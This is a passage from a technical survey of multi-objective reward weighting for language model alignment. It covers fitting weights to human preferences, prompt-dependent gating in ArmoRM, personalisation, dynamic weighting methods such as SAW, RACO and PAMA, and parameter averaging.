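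RewardBench's overall score gives equal weight to ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Weights that do well on this mixture may be wrong for a children's homework assistant or a medical search tool. The score also depends on who labelled the correct answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares its best reward model with a rival on difficult chat. The model came within 2.2 percentage points of the rival wherever people had supplied the correct answers, but trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points wherever GPT-4 had. The rival's training data included judgements by GPT-4, which may explain its lead. A developer who searches for weights on such a benchmark could end up matching GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

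Luck can also inflate the winning score. Suppose 100 unrelated weight vectors each had a true accuracy of 88%. The best of them would score about 94% by chance on a test set of 200 pairs, and about 89.5% on 2,985 pairs. The real effect is smaller because similar weight vectors make similar mistakes, so luck is probably a minor problem for NVIDIA's five weights. Scoring the chosen weights on data kept out of the search would remove this inflation. Testing them on another benchmark, such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), would also show whether they work on a different mixture of tasks.

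Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that they might not need weights. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. They point out that a single score needs no weighted sum and avoids conflicts between objectives during training. The annotators then make the trade-offs when they decide how helpful a response is, and the developer can no longer see or change them.

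### Fitting weights to choices

With records of people's choices, a developer can estimate the weights that best explain them. The method combines the weighted sum with the Bradley–Terry model:

1. Response a has the total w·r(a), which is shorthand for w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + …, and response b has the total w·r(b).
2. Bradley–Terry turns the difference between the totals into a probability: P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(r(a) − r(b)))).
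3. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives log(P / (1 − P)) = w·(r(a) − r(b)).

This is logistic regression, with the differences in rewards as inputs and the weights as coefficients. The best weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. The logarithm of this probability is a concave function of w, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

The lock example shows how it works, with rewards of (0.9, 0.2) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (0.2, 0.9) for C. Suppose 67% of people choose A over C and 65% choose A over B. The log-odds are 0.71 and 0.62, which gives two equations:

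0.7w₁ − 0.7w₂ = 0.71 and 0.4w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0.62.

The solution is about (3.2, 2.1), or (0.60, 0.40) after rescaling. But if only 60% of people had chosen A over B, the rescaled weights would be (0.99, 0.01). With 100 respondents, an error of five percentage points is common, so these two comparisons are nearly useless for estimating the weights. They are too similar because both mainly measure how much harmlessness people would give up for more helpfulness.

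A comparison involving a poor response, E, works much better. E has rewards of (0.1, 0.1), so it is worse than B on both objectives. The table shows the estimated weight on helpfulness when the developer combines the 67% result for A over C with one other result.

| Other comparison | Share choosing the first response | Weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 0.60 |
| A over B | 60% | 0.99 |
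| B over E | 88% | 0.60 |
| B over E | 83% | 0.63 |

Asking people whether they prefer a response that is better in every way shows how consistently they choose, which makes their other answers easier to interpret.

### What choices can't identify

Consistency matters because the fit can't separate how strongly people lean towards an objective from how carefully they choose. The fitted weights can be written as a scale multiplied by weights that sum to 1. The 67% who chose A over C could come from careless people with a strong preference (a scale of 2 and weights of (0.75, 0.25)) or from careful people with a very slight one (a scale of 20 and weights of (0.525, 0.475)). Varied comparisons can determine the ratio of the weights, but the scale always mixes strength of feeling with random error. If a developer trains with the fitted weights without rescaling them, this error affects the optimisation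 strength, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling λ.

Correlated objectives are another problem. If helpfulness and correctness rise and fall together, the developer can estimate their combined weight from people's choices but not how to divide it between them. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.94 between two inputs makes each coefficient's variance about nine times as large, so the developer needs roughly nine times as many comparisons for the same precision. The effect is similar in logistic regression.

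Some trade-offs never come up in the data. HelpSteer2's responses average 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so most comparisons reveal little about how much coherence people would give up for something else. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset doesn't represent every combination of attributes equally. Fitting the weights still produces one for a rare trade-off, but only by extrapolating from common ones.

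Noise in the ratings also tends to pull a weight towards zero, because people's choices correlate less with a rating that is partly random. *Poolwise* puts the reliability of a single annotator at 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Coherence could therefore get a small fitted weight even if people care about it a lot. HelpSteer2 reduces the problem by having at least three people rate each response.

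### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weight vector can't account for trade-offs that change from prompt to prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that sets its weights for each prompt.

ArmoRM works in four steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and response, and an added layer predicts ratings on 19 objectives.
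2. The model subtracts part of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings.
3. A small network called a gate reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they sum to 1.
4. The model multiplies the corrected ratings by the weights and adds them.

The second step was necessary because most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Since the weights could not be negative, any combination of those ratings would also favour long responses. The researchers chose the size of each subtraction so that the corrected rating did not correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. NVIDIA makes a similar correction with a single negative weight. Either correction can go too far, because some long responses are better for containing more.

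To train the gate, the researchers froze the rest of the model and fitted the gate to pairwise choices from 10 datasets, with a separate scale parameter β. The full ArmoRM system scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also had different training data and there was no version with fixed weights.

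The gate has the same limits as any other method that fits weights to people's choices, and it has to learn the trade-off for each kind of prompt from only part of the data. It also gives the same weights to everyone who sends the same prompt.

The gate's weights also don't reliably show what decided a comparison. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4, but both responses are equally safe, helpfulness alone decides the comparison. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies newer reward models that send prompts to specialised components, called experts. It argues that the weights in these models show only which prompts an expert receives, not how it scores the responses. It proposes explaining an expert through the pairs of responses in which it contributes most to the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected response. For a weighted sum, an objective's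 contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference in its reward between the two responses.

A large weight may even be a sign that an objective doesn't matter. ArmoRM's weights must sum to 1 and β is the same for all prompts, so the gate can't shrink all the weights or lower β when annotators disagree about a certain kind of prompt. It can still predict a near-even split by moving weight to an objective on which the responses barely differ.

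To cope with annotators who apply different criteria, *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a gate that combines several experts based on the whole sequence of an agent's states and actions. In a language model, the equivalent would be a gate that reads both the prompt and the response. The response could then influence the weights used to judge it. ArmoRM avoids this by showing its gate only the prompt.

### Asking one user

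A single user's choices can narrow down that user's weights directly. A and C tie when the weight on helpfulness, w, is 0.5, so a user who prefers A to C must have w above 0.5. The same user then chooses between A, which totals 0.2 + 0.7w, and a response F with rewards of (0.7, 0.6), which totals 0.6 + 0.1w. A has the higher total only if 0.6w is more than 0.4, which means w is above 2/3. Choosing A therefore puts w above 2/3, and choosing F puts it between 0.5 and 2/3.

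If users never made mistakes, each well-chosen question could halve the remaining range, and ten questions would determine w to within 0.001. Real users are less consistent. Someone with w = 0.7 and a scale of 5 would choose A over C 80% of the time but A over F only 52% of the time. Users answer almost at random on the questions that would narrow the range most. It's safer to treat each answer as evidence than as proof, by using the logistic model again, this time fitted to one person.

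*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating a user's weights with few questions. The method first learns a set of shared reward functions from many users' choices, then estimates only the weights for each new user. Nobody has to choose the objectives beforehand. GPT-4's labels for the learned functions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

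The learned functions aren't unique. For example, weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness are equivalent to weights of 0.5 on helpfulness plus harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness minus harmlessness. Both predict the same choices, so the weights have no meaning apart from the functions they multiply. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary, since doubling the weights and halving the rewards changes nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights to keep the fit stable.

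For each new question, the method looks for the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. It keeps a matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) · d·dᵀ + β·I,

where d is the difference in rewards in an earlier question, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H is large in directions that earlier questions have tested well. The next question is the one with the largest value of dᵀH⁻¹d, so it tests the direction about which least is known. After a choice between A and C, for instance, the method would favour a pair in which one response is better on both objectives, like B and E. In a test on the PRISM data, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

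### How well personal weights work

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate 84 users, each preferring two traits in a response, such as formality and concision. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the personalised response to the original model's. The comparison methods are VPL, which infers a hidden profile from a user's answers, and PAL, which scores a response by its distance from the user's ideal.

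| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

On the PRISM data, also with simulated judgements, the method won 76.7% of comparisons after five answers and 80.2% after ten. System prompts that the PRISM participants wrote for themselves won 61.9%. Answering a few comparisons therefore worked better than describing one's preferences in words, at least according to a simulated judge.

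The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers focused on science and technology. Each volunteer made 15 choices that set the weights, then 15 more between a personalised response and one from GPT-4o. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The paper's abstract mentions 10 responses, but this study used 15. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent.

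This result may overstate the value of personal weights. To make a personalised response, GPT-4o revised its original answer in many styles, and the method picked the revision that best matched the user's weights. The volunteers never saw a revision picked with average weights, so part of the 67% could come from revision itself or from styles that most people like. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, personal ratings had only a slight advantage over pooled ones.

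Learning the shared reward functions also requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, and few public datasets include such overlapping judgments. Shenfeld and colleagues had to use simulated choices for much of their work, including to learn the reward functions used in the human study.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and as a single point. It treats the weights as uncertain and draws on patterns that users share, which should help most when a user has answered only a few questions. Uncertainty about the weights is useful for deciding whether to ask another question or how cautiously to personalise. Shenfeld and colleagues already use it to choose questions, though not in the final weights. It doesn't by itself change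 which response has the highest expected score, because the total score is linear in the weights and so its expected value depends only on their average.

### When choices are a poor guide

All of these methods assume that people's choices show what they want, but choices can depend on how people are asked. In the study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, annotators rated two responses separately and then compared them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. They also chose the second response more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%). The second response may have been fresher in annotators' minds, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

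A developer can correct for the order in which answers appear by randomising it, or by adding a constant to the logistic model to absorb any advantage of coming second. Flattery is harder to correct for because it can affect people's choices whatever the order. If users choose flattering answers, as OpenAI believes they sometimes do, a model that accurately fits their choices will give flattery a positive weight.

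The developer can then override the fitted weights. To do this for flattery, the developer has to include a separate reward for it in the fit, then set its weight to zero. If the developer leaves flattery out, the fit will instead raise the weights of rewards that correlate with it. Suppose friendliness and flattery each have a true weight of 1, and the friendlier answer in every pair is more flattering by the same amount as it is friendlier. A fit without flattery will give friendliness a weight of 2, and training will make the model more flattering even though there is no reward for flattery.

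Personal weights also suit some objectives better than others. A user who prefers full lock-picking instructions to every safer answer reveals a high weight on helpfulness, but the people whose locks are at risk had no say in that choice. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by personalising seven attributes that are mostly matters of style, including length, formality and humour. But one of the seven was whether an answer sounds confident or uncertain, and a user who always picks the confident answer may end up with a model whose answers leave out real uncertainty.

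## Changing the weights during training

Developers usually keep the weights fixed throughout training. The main reason to change them is that a model learns some objectives faster than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a single reward at a time. The model's responses were shortest after about 165 steps of training for brevity alone, but it took more than 240 steps of training for clarity alone to reach its best clarity score. With fixed weights, brevity would keep its full weight after the model had little left to learn about it.

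He, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAW* why this can do harm. Once nearly every response scores well on an objective, the remaining differences are mostly noise. GRPO adds this noise to the total reward, and GDPO magnifies it by standardising each reward separately. Which objective levels off first depends on the task. When they trained a model to call software tools, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising.

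### Rewarding a larger hypervolume

*Dynamic reward weighting* means adjusting the rewards or their weights during training. The 2025 paper proposes two methods. The first is for developers who already have weights, and it uses a measure called hypervolume to detect progress.

The *hypervolume* of a set of results is the size of the region they dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. In the lock example, the full instructions (A) had rewards of (0.9, 0.2), so A covers a rectangle of area 0.18 from the origin. The near-refusal (C), at (0.2, 0.9), also covers 0.18. The two rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.04, so together they cover 0.32. Adding the middle answer (B), at (0.5, 0.5), fills in a 0.3 by 0.3 square and raises the hypervolume by 0.09 to 0.41. This increase is B's hypervolume contribution. Adding a response that B dominates would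 not increase the hypervolume.

The method treats each version of the model as a result, and works as follows:

1. Measure the starting model's average reward on each objective, using validation prompts, and store the scores.
2. Let the model write several responses to each training prompt, and calculate their weighted totals with the developer's weights.
3. Multiply every total by a common factor, which is 1 at the first step, and update the model.
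4. Measure the new model on the validation prompts and calculate its hypervolume contribution, ΔHV. If it is positive, add the new scores to the store.
5. Set the next factor to 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV), and return to step 2.

Because tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, the factor is 0.5 when the model makes no progress and never exceeds 2. A contribution of 0.09 gives a factor of 0.63.

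This method multiplies the whole total, so despite the paper's title, the objectives keep the relative weights that the developer set. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and clarity is the share of responses that pass a check for words that mark explicit steps, such as "first" and "second". Each figure is an average over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model that a run produced.

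| Weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Fixed weights | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| | Hypervolume-guided | 0.850 | 619 | 0.970 |
| (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) | Fixed weights | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| | Hypervolume-guided | 0.825 | 683 | 0.955 |
| (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | Fixed weights | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| | Hypervolume-guided | 0.840 | 731 | 0.967 |

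The method improved all three measures when the weights favoured accuracy. Accuracy fell with balanced weights, and responses got longer with weights that favoured efficiency.

These differences may be mostly chance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor shared by all the rewards in the group. He and colleagues note this when explaining why constant scaling makes no difference to their own method under GRPO. Standard GRPO should therefore train the model the same way with or without the hypervolume factor. The largest gain in accuracy, 1.8 percentage points, is at most nine problems.

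The factor does affect training with REINFORCE and RLOO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. With them, it acts like a learning rate that rises when the model has just made progress. Accuracy improved in five of six comparisons with these algorithms, and all three measures improved in three of the six. But the REINFORCE runs varied so much that the researchers repeated each three times and reported the one that converged fastest.

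### Letting gradients set the weights

The second method does change the weights, and is for developers who have no preferences to give it. It starts with equal weights and uses the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective's average reward fastest. Write gᵢ for the gradient of objective i. Each step has three parts:

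1. Calculate the objective's influence, Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).
2. Multiply its weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Here η is the learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly.
3. Train the model with the new weights.

An objective has a large influence if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others. A long gradient suggests that the model still has much to learn about the objective. Suppose accuracy has a gradient of (2, 0) and brevity has a gradient of (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is (1.5, 0.5), so accuracy's influence is 3 and brevity's is −0.5. If η/μ is 0.1, one update moves the weights from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.59, 0.41).

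The rule comes from finding the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of the rewards at the next step. A small update with weights w changes objective k by about η · gₖ · Σ wᵢgᵢ. Adding these changes over all the objectives gives η · Σ wᵢIᵢ, where Iᵢ is the influence of objective i, so the sum grows fastest when all the weight goes to the objective with the largest influence. A penalty for moving far from the previous weights keeps the rule from shifting all the weight there at once.

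In the GRPO experiment, the weight on brevity quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of that weight moved to accuracy. The trained model scored 0.836 for accuracy and 0.980 for clarity, and its responses averaged 650 tokens. Three runs with fixed weights reached accuracies of 0.830 to 0.836, but their responses averaged 831 to 861 tokens and scored at most 0.960 for clarity. With REINFORCE, the method did better than the fixed weights on all three measures. With RLOO, it did better on length and clarity, but its accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the best fixed weights.

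The advantage under GRPO looks less impressive next to the previous table, where fixed weights of (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) scored 0.837 and 0.970, also with 650 tokens. The two experiments used different learning-rate schedules and different limits on each update, and these settings seem to have mattered about as much as the weights.

Calculating a gradient for every objective also takes a lot of compute. The method needed fewer steps to reach its Pareto front (62.6 on average under GRPO, compared with 71.5 for fixed weights), but training took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume-guided method. The researchers also report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which consistently lost accuracy as their responses got shorter, a conflict that no weighting rule can remove.

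### What fixed weights can and cannot reach

Another argument for dynamic weights is that, according to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, fixed weights provably miss the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. On a graph of two objectives, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and the best result for those weights is the last one the line touches as it slides outwards. B lies in a dent between A and C. The line from A to C passes through (0.5, 0.6), and B is 0.1 below that point on harmlessness. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C, so no fixed weights select B.

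This argument assumes the model must choose one of the three responses, but a language model can assign a probability to each. An even mixture of A and C averages (0.55, 0.55), which beats B. If mixtures are allowed, B is no longer Pareto-optimal in average reward, so maximizing a weighted sum loses nothing by excluding it.

Likewise, choosing between any two models with a fair coin gives average rewards halfway between theirs, and a biased coin can give any other point on the line segment joining them. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, so every point on its Pareto front is best, or tied for best, under some weighted sum of the rewards.

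At equal weights, A, C and all mixtures of the two tie with a total of 0.55. The penalty for moving away from the reference model breaks the tie, since only one set of probabilities maximises the reward minus the penalty. In the earlier example, with an optimisation strength of λ = 10, weights of (0.5, 0.5) gave averages of (0.54, 0.54) and weights of (0.6, 0.4) gave (0.71, 0.37). Weights between these two settings give averages between those two results.

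Under these ideal conditions, changing the weights during training achieves nothing that fixed weights can't. Suppose that each step finds the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the previous version of the model. By the formula for π*, step t multiplies the probability of response y by exp(η · wₜ·r(y)) and rescales. After T steps, the factors combine into

exp(η · T · w̄·r(y)),

where w̄ is the average of all the weight vectors used. Training with the fixed weights w̄ and λ = ηT gives exactly the same model. Alternating between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) ends where (0.5, 0.5) does, and B is just as unlikely.

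The dent returns if every response has to be balanced, because that rules out mixtures of A and C. The developer then needs to score each response with something other than a weighted sum. Multiplying the two rewards, for example, gives A and C 0.18 each and B 0.25. Scoring each response by its lower reward, as worst-case weights do, also selects B.

The dent can also return if the model is limited. The coin-flip argument needs a model that can imitate any mixture of two others, which may not be possible with a single set of parameters. For example, a model that always returns its most probable response can't choose randomly between A and C for a given prompt, although it can answer some prompts with A and others with C. The 2025 paper points out that average rewards are a complicated, non-convex function of a model's parameters, which makes dents possible but doesn't show that they exist.

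The reported gains probably come from training dynamics instead. A model that beats another on every objective also has a higher weighted total at any positive weights. So when a dynamic method beats a fixed-weight run on accuracy, length and clarity, the fixed-weight run did not find the best model for its own weights, perhaps because it stopped too early or got stuck. A dent can't explain such a win, because some other achievable result always has a higher weighted total than a result in a dent, whatever the weights.

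### Combining gradients

When two objectives conflict, an update that helps one may harm the other, so gradient-combining methods look for an update that helps both. Many of them build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. These methods usually work with losses, which training should lower, so each gradient points towards a higher loss and the model moves the opposite way.

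MGDA chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient, d, as short as possible. Each objective's gradient gᵢ then satisfies gᵢ·d ≥ |d|², because otherwise giving gᵢ slightly more weight would make d shorter. A small step against d therefore lowers every loss, unless d is zero. When d is zero, no direction improves all the objectives at once, and the model is *Pareto-stationary* (also called Pareto-critical).

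If two losses have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), equal weights combine them into (1.5, 0.5), and a step against this vector lowers the first loss but raises the second. MGDA's weights of 0.23 and 0.77 give (0.15, 0.77), and a step against that vector lowers both losses at the same rate.

But MGDA favours objectives with short gradients, including those the model has nearly finished learning, which is the opposite of what dynamic weights are supposed to do. If the second gradient were (0, 0.1), its objective would get 99.9% of the weight and training would almost stop. MGDA also needs a full gradient for every objective, which takes a lot of compute and memory in a model with billions of parameters.

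*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids that computation with a method called PAMA, which replaces the gradients with advantages. An advantage measures how much better the model's choice turned out than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted combination closest to zero. For a single choice with advantages of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, this combination is the smaller advantage, 0.3. If either advantage is zero, so is the result, so PAMA reinforces only choices that every objective favours.

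He and Maghsudi give a proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. This guarantee is limited, because a model trained to the limit on helpfulness alone is also Pareto-stationary. In their test with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, PAMA produced longer and more positive film reviews than a fixed weighted sum did. In the mathematics experiments described above, its accuracy was only 34% to 38%, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights, and its responses nearly filled the 2,048 tokens allowed. This may be because PAMA ignores negative advantages, so it never directly discourages a bad response. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the researchers who ran the mathematics experiments had to write their own version of PAMA.

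*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, which starts from weights the developer supplies. RACO needs no reward models because it builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It computes the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favours the objective that would otherwise gain least. A constant limits the size of the correction.

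The correction is a mixture of the objectives' gradients, and it can depend too heavily on an objective that the developer considers minor. RACO therefore caps each gradient's coefficient in the mixture at that objective's weight. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, so the minor objective's part of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, any point RACO converges to is both Pareto-stationary and stationary for the developer's own weighted loss. Ordinary training with fixed weights also aims for a stationary point of that loss. RACO follows a different path during training, so it may find a better stationary point or make more progress in the time available, but it can't reach parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums can't reach.

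The route seems to matter. Chen and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries in which the better one was longer 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method they tested on a Llama model improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. On safety questions, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods across four models. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. At equal weights it won 47% to 71%, and less than half in three of the eight pairings of model and rival. GPT-5.1 was told to put harmlessness first, which counted against RACO when a rival gave up more helpfulness for safety.

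*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) also uses DPO but no developer weights. It divides each objective's gradient by its loss before solving MGDA's problem, so that finished objectives don't get most of the weight. An objective with a large loss and a short gradient gets a larger weight, because that combination suggests it is still far from its minimum. In a two-dimensional test problem whose two losses are lowest at the same point, this method came within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps. Equal weights took 1,201 steps, and plain MGDA never came that close.

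The method computes its weights from the rescaled gradients but applies them to the original ones, so it loses MGDA's guarantee of improving every objective. With gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) and losses of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined gradient is (2.0, 0.4), and a step against it raises the second loss. The guarantee still holds when the losses are equal. DPO losses all start at the same value (0.69), so the problem may be small in practice.

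The measured benefits are also small. GPT-4o compared responses from trained versions of Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, with the best responses in a public dataset. MGDA-Decoupled raised the share of wins minus losses by 2.3 percentage points over the untrained model, the only statistically significant overall gain. It won 56.5% of comparisons on helpfulness, compared with 56.3% for equal weights. On a smaller Qwen model, a version that scales every gradient to the same length did slightly better on three of the four objectives.

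### Weights from reward spread or a second network

SAW, proposed by He and colleagues, does not need a separate gradient for each objective. It weights each objective by the coefficient of variation of its reward, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean in the current batch. If a share p of responses earn a yes/no reward, its coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). For example, if 90% of responses are safe and 10% are brief enough, the coefficients are 0.33 for safety and 3 for brevity, which become weights of 0.1 and 0.9 when rescaled to sum to 1.

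An objective's weight falls as the model gets better at it. However, an objective that the model rarely achieves gets a very high weight, even if the model can't learn it. At a success rate of 1%, the coefficient is nearly 10. Adding a constant to a reward also changes the weights, as He and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for Bradley–Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary.

He and colleagues compared SAW with the gradient-based method from the 2025 paper. The first two columns show tool-calling accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the third shows a language model's ratings out of 20 for the quality and conciseness of summaries.

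| Training method | Tools, 1.5 billion parameters | Tools, 3 billion parameters | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

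SAW came first in every group, but on tools it led the gradient-based method by at most 0.2 percentage points, except with the 3-billion-parameter model under GRPO. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it added less than 3% to the time for each training step, while gradient-based weights added 159% to 189%. All of these experiments had only two rewards.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to propose weights for each prompt. The language model writes responses with those weights as an extra input, and learns to imitate the 70% that score best. The second network then learns from two signals. One favours weights that make the selected responses more probable, which Xu and colleagues describe as "easy" for the current model to use. The other favours weights calculated from the responses' own rewards.

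The second signal is circular because it gives the most weight to whatever a response already does best. With the paper's settings, answer A's rewards of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness produce weights of 0.80 and 0.20. In a comparison of weight sources, training with these reward-based weights alone gave worse results than training with random ones. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the full method usually matched or beat the methods it was compared with, but the paper contains no proof that the two networks converge.

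### Weights that help learning and weights people endorse

All these rules adjust the weights based on how training is going, which doesn't show what people want. An objective may be hard to learn because its reward is noisy or because the model is too small, but neither makes the objective more important.

| Method | What sets the weights | Role of the developer's weights | Proven end point |
|---|---|---|---|
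| PAMA | Advantages | None | Pareto-stationary |
| RACO | Gradients | Starting point for each update | Stationary for the developer's weighted loss |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Gradients and losses | None | None |
| Meta-Aligner | A second network | Supplied after training | None |
| SAW | Spread of rewards | Optional multiplier | None |

If changing the weights during training produces a model that is better on every objective, nobody has reason to object to the weights used along the way. But many of the results are mixed. Under RLOO, gradient-based weights gave responses that were 123 tokens shorter than those from the most accurate fixed-weight run, but accuracy was one percentage point lower. Deciding whether that is an improvement requires weighting accuracy against length, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

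The rules also contain value judgements. The gradient-based method maximises the plain sum of the rewards, so an extra 1% of responses with words like "first" and "second" counts as much as an extra 1% of correct answers. Its derivation would work equally well for any other weighted sum, so a developer could choose weights that reflect their preferences. Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that fixed weights can be unfair to objectives that are harder to learn or that matter to a minority. They treat equal weights as neutral because their four datasets had no natural order of importance, but accept that some applications might need to put safety first.

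A separate list of priorities helps only if training reflects it. SAW lets a developer multiply its weights by fixed priorities. With priorities of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for brevity, and the example's SAW weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.07 and 0.27. Brevity then has almost four times the weight of safety, although one response in ten is still unsafe. RACO's theorem gives more protection because it ties the end point to the developer's weights.

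Another option is to build priorities into the rule that sets the weights. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering system from Alibaba whose training weights depend on risk, as well as on how difficult an objective is and how much it overlaps with others. Someone still has to decide how much extra weight a given risk deserves, because training signals can't determine it.

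## Leaving the weights open until the model is used

Most of the methods so far fix the weights by the time training ends. A steerable model instead accepts a weight vector when someone uses it, so the developer can change the weights without retraining and use different weights for different users. Training a separate model for every weight vector would take too much compute, so steerable methods train one model per objective, a single model for all weights, or no new model.

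### Averaging parameters

Rame and colleagues train one model for each objective, always starting from the same fine-tuned model. To serve a weight vector w, they average the models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

θ = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + … + wₙ·θₙ.

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of the model trained on objective i. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness model and 0.10 in the harmlessness model, weights of (0.6, 0.4) make it 0.22 in the combined model. The combined model, called a rewarded soup, is an ordinary model of the same size.

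It is surprising that this works, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. A toy network with parameters a and b and output a·b shows why the models need a common starting point. If training starts at (1, 1) and produces two models, (1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.2), both output 1.2, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), outputs 1.21. A third model, (−1.0, −1.2), also outputs 1.2 because the signs cancel, but averaging it with the first model gives (0.1, −0.1), which outputs −0.01. Large networks also have many parameter settings that give the same output, and models trained separately from scratch can end up in different ones. Fine-tuning usually keeps models close enough to their common starting point for averaging to work.

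In tests with LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the soups scored higher on both rewards than a straight line between the two specialised models' scores would predict. The soups, which needed only two training runs, also did about as well as models trained separately for each weight vector. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods by the area that each one's front left uncovered, so lower is better. On news summaries, soups left 0.367 uncovered and separate training left 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.

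This is not guaranteed. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best model for a weighted sum may not be any average of the specialised models. Even if a suitable average exists, its mixing coefficients may differ from the weights the user requested. Rame and colleagues found that using the requested weights as coefficients works in practice, but a developer can also test several mixtures on validation examples and keep the best.

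### Combining predictions

Shi and colleagues leave the parameters alone and combine the specialised models' probabilities instead. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), follows from the formula for the optimal model π*:

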